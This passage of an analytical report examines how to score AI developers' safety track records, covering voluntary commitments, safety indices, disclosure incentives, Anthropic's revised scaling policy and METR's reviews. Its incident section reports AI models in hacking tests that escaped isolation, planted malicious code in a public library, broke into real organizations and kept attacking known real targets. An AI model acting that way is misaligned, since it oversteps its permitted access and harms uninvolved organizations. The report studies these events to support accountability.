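The 2026 defense act also gave the Defense Department until 18 December 2026 to issue guidance on counting work for private customers as past performance. PilieroMazza says the guidance must cover how to verify such work. Counting this work could help AI developers that have sold little to the government but have kept their promises to businesses. The guidance must also cover alternatives to past performance for purchases with little precedent, such as demonstrations and tests of the technology. Agencies that relied on demonstrations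 alone would favor whichever developer had the most capable model ready first, even if it had done little testing for rare dangers.

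## Scoring AI companies against their voluntary commitments

People who score AI companies from outside have to rely mostly on what the companies publish, whereas federal officials who rate a contractor have usually seen its work. The most detailed attempt to score AI companies so far covers promises that 16 of them made to the White House.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting on their limitations. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines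 which ones the companies kept.

### Eight promises, 30 indicators

The commitments were too vague to score as written. One, for example, includes "protecting children" with no detail about what a company has to do. The researchers took 30 phrases from the text, two to seven per commitment, and wrote a pass-or-fail test for each. To pass the test for protecting children, a company has to work with groups that fight child sexual abuse and design its services to reduce that kind of misuse.

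The researchers accepted only evidence that a company itself had published by the end of 2024, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because it gives each company control over its own score. A company scores zero on an indicator if its documents are inadequate or if the researchers found none. A zero therefore means that the company had not shown it kept the promise, and does not prove that it broke it.

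Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each passed half the indicators at random would agree about half the time.

### One indicator, step by step

The companies promised that only people "whose job function requires it" would have access to model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To pass, a company has to show that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

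| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service that controls staff access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | Strong access controls on its AI technology, and logs of access requests | 1 |
| Anthropic | Access management tools in its safety framework, but no specific limit on access to weights | 0 |
| Salesforce | Nothing relevant | 0 |

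Microsoft's point looks generous next to Anthropic's zero, since the reason given for Microsoft's score doesn't mention weights either. Small decisions like this affect the ranking, because each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and one more indicator would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI for first place.

### Where companies scored well and badly

OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

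The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership itself earned them up to two points for sharing information, which could explain about 7 percentage points of the gap.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
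| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
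| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The score for labeling is high partly because companies whose models don't produce audio or images, including Anthropic, automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference matches the effect of including Palantir, a data analysis company that received full marks automatically because it doesn't develop frontier models. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to pass, so some disclosure seems possible.

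All 16 companies described what their models can do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Only five had published safety tests for severe risks. Customers evidently give companies a reason to advertise capabilities, but seem to give them much less reason to publish safety tests.

### A second scorecard with a different leader

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Only four of the nine had signed the White House commitments.

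| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index (July 2026, maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |

The other five companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received a D- or an F.

Anthropic and OpenAI swap places largely because the two scorecards cover different things. Anthropic scored zero on the commitment to help with society's greatest challenges, which includes supporting climate and cancer research and training workers to use AI. These activities have little to do with whether a model is safe. Without that commitment, Anthropic would have led OpenAI by 89% to 85%. The scorecards are also 18 months apart, so some of the difference could reflect real changes at the companies.

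The index covers several things that the White House commitments leave out. One of its six areas is existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and no company scored above a D+ for it. The experts also criticized the companies' growing military work. They described the weakening of earlier promises to pause development, including Anthropic's, as "moving goalposts". A scorer who checks only a company's current promises would miss the weakening, so a track record has to include earlier promises as well.

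Meta's results differ less than they appear to, because the two assessments used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The index's experts can mark a company down for a weak policy and can draw on news reports and companies' survey answers. Their grades are therefore more informative, but also depend more on who the experts are.

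The letter grades are rather crude for a customer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, but OpenAI was only 0.02 points short of a C+. The order of the companies is more useful because the two scorecards agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Google, and Google is ahead of Meta.

### Publishing is not the same as doing

Suppose one developer follows 24 of 30 good practices but publishes evidence of only 12, while a rival follows 18 and publishes evidence of all 18. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the rival scores 60% and the first developer 40%, although the first developer is more careful. The first developer could catch up fastest by writing more documents. Anthropic, for example, might have gained its missing point on access to weights by adding a sentence to its safety framework.

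The index has a milder version of this problem. Ten of its 37 indicators cover information sharing, where Anthropic received its best grade, a B+. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

There is still a good case for scoring disclosure. Customers can't reward precautions they don't know about, and when a company publishes a specific claim, its staff and outside researchers can dispute it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments alongside its actions. Such a page is close to a safety track record, except that the company decides what counts as success and can be generous to itself. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards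 for people who report security flaws, but had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

### How honest reporting can spoil a record

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed.

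The tests were hacking exercises built with the security company Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

Anthropic's record then got worse because it kept looking. While collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found some that its first search had missed, and these revealed a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

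In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it recognized a real target, but when researchers reran that test from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

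Other developers had similar problems, but the public learned about them in different ways.

| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents | Anthropic searched its records and announced the results, three in July and one in September |
| Meta | A model broke into another company's service | Meta announced it in August and promised a report |
| Google | Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May | Google confirmed it in September, after a newspaper report |

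Meta also blamed a mistake in Irregular's setup, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular also ran the Google tests. Google "kept it quiet for months", according to the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

A simple count of incidents would rank Anthropic last and put a developer that had never searched its records first, with zero. It would also make each developer look careless for a mistake made by a supplier they shared. These intrusions happened during safety testing, which earns credit on both scorecards. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could behave this badly, so publishing every test result would not have warned customers either.

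### What to credit and what to penalize

A developer that discovers an embarrassing failure can announce it or hope that nobody finds out. Suppose a scorer deducts s points for a failure that the developer reports, and h points for one that it hides and others expose. If the chance of exposure is q, reporting is better for the developer's score only when

s < q × h

If hidden and reported failures carry the same penalty, a developer that cares only about its score will never report one. When a hidden failure has a one in four chance of being exposed, the scorer has to penalize it more than four times as heavily as a reported one to make reporting the better choice.

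The scorer also has to reward developers for searching for incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for its searches because it published how many records it checked, how it checked them and what it had missed at first. A developer that reports no incidents and describes no search should get "unknown" for that entry, since otherwise it could protect its score by not searching. It also makes sense to measure delay from the day a developer discovers a failure. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. To judge Google fairly, a scorer would need to know when the company learned about the May intrusions.

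None of this should cancel out the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Its record should include those omissions and the damage to the organizations involved. Its July explanation was too confident, but penalizing it heavily for the correction would encourage companies to defend their first account. The simplest solution is probably to score conduct and candor separately, so that readers can see both.

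Customers might look only at the number of incidents. In that case, a developer that discloses its failures makes customers more likely to notice them, while rivals that disclose less keep their business. An honest developer would face less of this risk if someone could check every developer.

### Evaluators and employees

Outside evaluators can see things that a company doesn't publish, but usually only with its permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR eight weeks, which can be extended, to investigate the intrusions. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The arrangement proved useful before the investigation was complete, because Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while preparing material for METR.

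Governments can check too, although their commitment can be uncertain. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Evaluators also make mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents it was testing, and had deliberately given internet access, had taken harmful actions against real people and organizations.

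Employees know the most about whether a company keeps its promises, but they risk losing their jobs if they talk. Around the beginning of October, it became public that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), some of the material they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organization.

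ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

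Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss people for leaking secrets, but can also use a confidentiality rule as an excuse. A fair track record would list the case as disputed and leave OpenAI's score unchanged until more evidence appears. The case may still make employees elsewhere more cautious with evaluators. Written permission to share confidential information, such as Anthropic gave for METR's investigation, would make such disputes less likely.

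### Laws that make promises checkable

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the index as a sign that voluntary safety promises are eroding before governments have a lasting replacement for them. California and the European Union have at least started to build one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can be illegal. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

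The 2026 intrusions might not have qualified as critical incidents under the law. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator such as METR.

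The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories that make the most advanced models agree to write a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test their models. They send their full reports to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only where this helps to reduce the risks, so regulators may learn a good deal that customers don't. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act.

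Neither law has had long to produce penalties, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. The maximum fines differ greatly. In the earlier example, a developer gains $2 billion by skipping its promised tests and, if customers have a 25% chance of noticing, expects to lose $0.95 billion in future profit. A California penalty of $1 million would barely change that calculation. If the developer had annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, and a 70% chance of paying it would be enough to make the developer keep its promise.

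Under both systems, developers write most of their own promises. A developer in California can weaken its safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

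## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and withdrew the best-known promise in it, which was to stop building and releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a framework. Eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The withdrawal is a useful test of whether customers punish a developer for giving up a safety promise, because Anthropic acted openly and cited its rivals as the reason.

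### How firm the promise was

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

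The promise always had an exception, which many readers seem to have missed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic could now reduce its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection, although it would then press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

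Anthropic also made smaller changes. In October 2024 it extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, and admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and left some basic techniques out of its tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The policy's changelog mentioned this, but the summary on Anthropic's website did not, so a customer who relied on the summaries would have missed it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the omission two months later.

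### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

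Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix on competitors covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
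| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make a strong argument for their safety | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary | One careless rival is enough to cancel it |
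| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay anything |

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that dramatically speeds up AI research. Suppose Anthropic builds one eight months before anyone else could, and needs a year to show that the model is safe. Anthropic would have to wait until a rival got close, perhaps for six months, and could then release the model with the safety work unfinished. If it were only one month ahead, it might not have to wait at all. Anthropic doesn't specify how many months make a "significant lead" and decides for itself whether it has one, often with little information about its rivals.

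The promise to delay is therefore strongest when a company is far ahead and can wait without losing its position. It does not apply when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to race is greatest.

Anthropic's main rivals already had similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its use of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Because three leading companies have such clauses, one reckless release by a fourth could give all three grounds to relax their safeguards.

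### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's explanation resembles the economists' models of racing. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when other developers did not keep to similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company was responsible for that impression. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

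The value of some safeguards depends on what rivals do. If thieves could steal an equally dangerous model from another company, an expensive security program at Anthropic would do little to protect the public. This argument is weaker for pausing to fix a model that might act dangerously on its own, because each such model adds to the danger.

Williams and Freund also argue that a company that has to pause when its models reach a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that they haven't reached it. Without that requirement, they say, the company may be more willing to admit how dangerous its models are. Both researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

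### What critics infer from the withdrawal

Critics argue that customers learn nothing from a promise if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. While a promise is easy to keep, sincere and opportunistic developers both keep it, so keeping it doesn't help customers tell the two apart.

Suppose a customer thinks a developer is equally likely to be steadfast or opportunistic. After two years in which the promise never requires a pause, the customer has no reason to change that estimate. Then competition intensifies and the developer withdraws the promise. If a steadfast developer had a 20% chance of doing this and an opportunistic one had an 80% chance, the customer's confidence that the developer is steadfast should fall from 50% to 20%.

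This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the old policy did demand effort, and Karnofsky emphasizes how much work it took to put the current weapons and security protections in place. Openly withdrawing a promise is also better evidence of honesty than secretly breaking it. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic published two revisions in the spring of 2025 that kept the old promise. Customers who read them could not have known that the person who would lead the rewrite might already want the promise gone.

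In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz reads the new version as having "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He notes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides which arguments are good.

On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February withdrawal. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than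 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement is good evidence that the withdrawal hurt Anthropic's reputation among people who follow AI safety, but weak evidence about customers. Some signatories presumably object more to Anthropic's hypocrisy than to its speed, and none had to stop using its models to sign.

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic replaced the pause promise with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and some outside review. It calls the goals "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. *Previous goals*, an archive on Anthropic's website, preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company has finished or changed. Anthropic had closed seven goals by 19 October 2026.

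| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, announced on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Propose policies for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
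| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Claude should have | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met, retired on 19 October |
| Get around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

A generous scorer could credit Anthropic with meeting six of the seven goals (86%), while a strict one who held each goal to its original wording and deadline, but allowed a day's delay, might credit only four (57%). The strict score seems more useful for comparing developers, because any developer could reach 100% if it could move its deadlines.

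The last result in the table is the most impressive. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for getting past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then built an automated attacker and compared it with the human entries on eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. It judged the result itself, though the test was specific enough for an outsider to repeat.

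Anthropic did worse on its constitution goal. It had been highly confident that it would thoroughly test its arguments about Claude's values, but it did less than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping may well have been a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, so its track record should include this as a partial miss.

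The July rewording, which Anthropic called a clarification, could delay the publication of changes to its constitution by months. Anthropic had planned to publish changes within 90 days of making them internally. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. If it changed the constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August.

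A developer can build a useful record on goals it sets itself if it keeps the original version and explains each change. Anthropic does both on its roadmap, where customers can see, for example, that it postponed the secure research environment to work on broader security improvements. But such a record mostly shows whether the company can plan and report accurately. It is weaker evidence of whether the goals were hard enough, and none of them commits Anthropic to hold back a model that proves too dangerous.

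The goals also mainly protect people other than customers, and the data report involved a conflict between the interests of the two groups. Many businesses want Anthropic to delete their data immediately, but keeping it helps the company detect misuse. Keeping the data could therefore improve Anthropic's score for protecting the public while making its product less attractive to a customer such as a bank.

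### A risk report and the number 2

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop them. It has to get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an expert would need to judge the risk. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has also been able to request one. The Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

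Anthropic has still let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examine parts of its reports. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), done for METR in October, covers that section of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

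METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Very fast progress could leave too little time for safety work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met if the company sees AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, or expects them to, probably because of AI's contribution, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year by some measure, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in a year.

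Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

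In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's phrase "less than two" was defensible, and a scorer who checked only whether it was true would probably have passed it. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, well short of the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

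A separate METR investigation, based on 11 weeks of access, concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of test scores estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, while other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the October speedup to AI.

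Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

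The reason is plausible, since publishing the evidence could have sped up the race. But withholding it means customers have to trust METR instead of checking the record themselves. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR controlled its own conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Employees are another check, but a weaker one since July, when Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 people.

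### The threshold arrives

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Its public statements had changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| August | AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 19 October | AI that dramatically accelerates research was plausible "as soon as early 2027" |
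| Early November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had crossed the line.

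The announcement supports both sides of the argument about the pause. Under the policy Anthropic abandoned in February, a similar threshold would have required stronger safeguards, and a pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic has since changed the definition twice, so nobody can be sure the old threshold would have been met. But Anthropic may have dropped the promise less than nine months before it could have had an effect. On the other hand, Anthropic might have been slower to admit it had reached the threshold if the admission could have forced it to pause.

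The threshold was also met before some of the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had expected to finish most of its roadmap goals by the time AI could accelerate research this much. On 19 October it was still working on two of them: keeping complete records of its AI development, and investigating attacks automatically. Both were due on 1 January 2027. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, but it can still choose to, as the policy has said explicitly since April.

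### What the withdrawal could have cost

In the reputation condition, g is what Anthropic gained by withdrawing the promise. The immediate gain was small, because nothing had yet required a pause. The main benefit was not having to pause later. To use invented numbers, if there was a 40% chance that the promise would have required a pause costing the company $10 billion, withdrawing it was worth an expected $4 billion.

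Anthropic announced the change, so p, the chance that a customer noticed, was close to 1 for those following AI policy and much lower for everyone else. If all customers noticed and δ was 0.95, withdrawing the promise would have been a mistake only if it reduced profit by more than about $210 million in every later quarter. If δ was 0.8, that threshold would have been $1 billion a quarter.

Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect a loss of $210 million in profit. Suppose quarterly sales would otherwise have grown by 40% to $15 billion, and half of each lost dollar of sales would have been profit. The company would then have lost $420 million in sales, and its sales would have grown by 36% instead of 40%.

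*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. But that was more than four months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, and Mowshowitz thinks growth has probably picked up again. New models, shortages of computing power, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which broke out in the same weeks as the withdrawal, could each easily affect sales more than a policy document. To isolate the withdrawal's effect, researchers would need to ask customers why they left, or compare customers who had read the policy with those who hadn't.

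The loss, m, was probably small. A pause would have protected the public but made customers wait longer for better models, so some customers may have been glad that Anthropic dropped the promise. Those who objected had few alternatives, because OpenAI and Google had also made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors did.

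## Release dates as forecasts: missed launches and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra

Few customers follow the dates on Anthropic's safety roadmap, but many want to know when the next model is coming. Release dates are easy to check, but a developer that wants a record of punctuality has a reason to launch a model before it is ready. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the following month because the model had failed its safety tests. Anyone judging OpenAI only on punctuality would have counted the cancellation against it.

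### What developers said and what happened

The table lists some prominent release forecasts since mid-2024. Companies announced some of the dates, executives gave others in posts or at events, and two came from leaks.

| Model | Who gave the date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic, June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | 4 November 2024, on time |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic, June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Never released |
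| Grok 3 | Elon Musk, July 2024 | By the end of 2024 | 17 February 2025, 48 days late |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (full release) | Google, December 2024 | January 2025 | 5 February 2025, 5 days late |
| o3-mini | Sam Altman, December 2024 | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025, on time |
| GPT-4.5 | Altman, 12 February 2025 | Within "weeks" | 27 February 2025, on time |
| GPT-5 | Altman, 4 April 2025 | In "a few months" | 7 August 2025, on time |
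| Llama 4 Behemoth | Leak from Meta, May 2025 | June 2025, since postponed to autumn or later | Not out by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Altman, June 2025 | Later that summer | 5 August 2025, on time |
| Grok 5 | Musk, August 2025 | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 1 September 2026 | "Soon" | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Leak from OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | October 2026 | Cancelled |

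Excluding leaks and forecasts of "soon" leaves nine forecasts with a deadline that outsiders could check, at least roughly. Five of them came true. The sample isn't random, and missed dates probably get more attention than met ones.

Altman was right all four times and Musk was wrong both times, but Altman's forecasts were much easier to meet because they used vague terms like "weeks" and "a few months". Altman also said the full o3 model would follow shortly after o3-mini, and it came out 75 days later. A scorer would have to decide in advance how long "shortly" is.

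The open-weight model, which anyone can download, shows how revised dates can make a record look better than it is. When Altman first postponed it in June, he promised it for later in the summer. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that he delayed it again in July, a week before the planned launch, to allow more safety tests. It still came out that summer, so the June forecast was correct, but a fair record would also list the earlier plan and both delays.

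Leaked dates belong in a separate list. When Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, it said only that the model was still in training, so missing the leaked June date did not break a public promise. Scoring leaked dates would also penalize companies whose employees talk to reporters.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of

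(f − o)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer makes three forecasts about its releases, and the second one fails.

| Chance of release by the deadline | Released in time? | (f − o)² |
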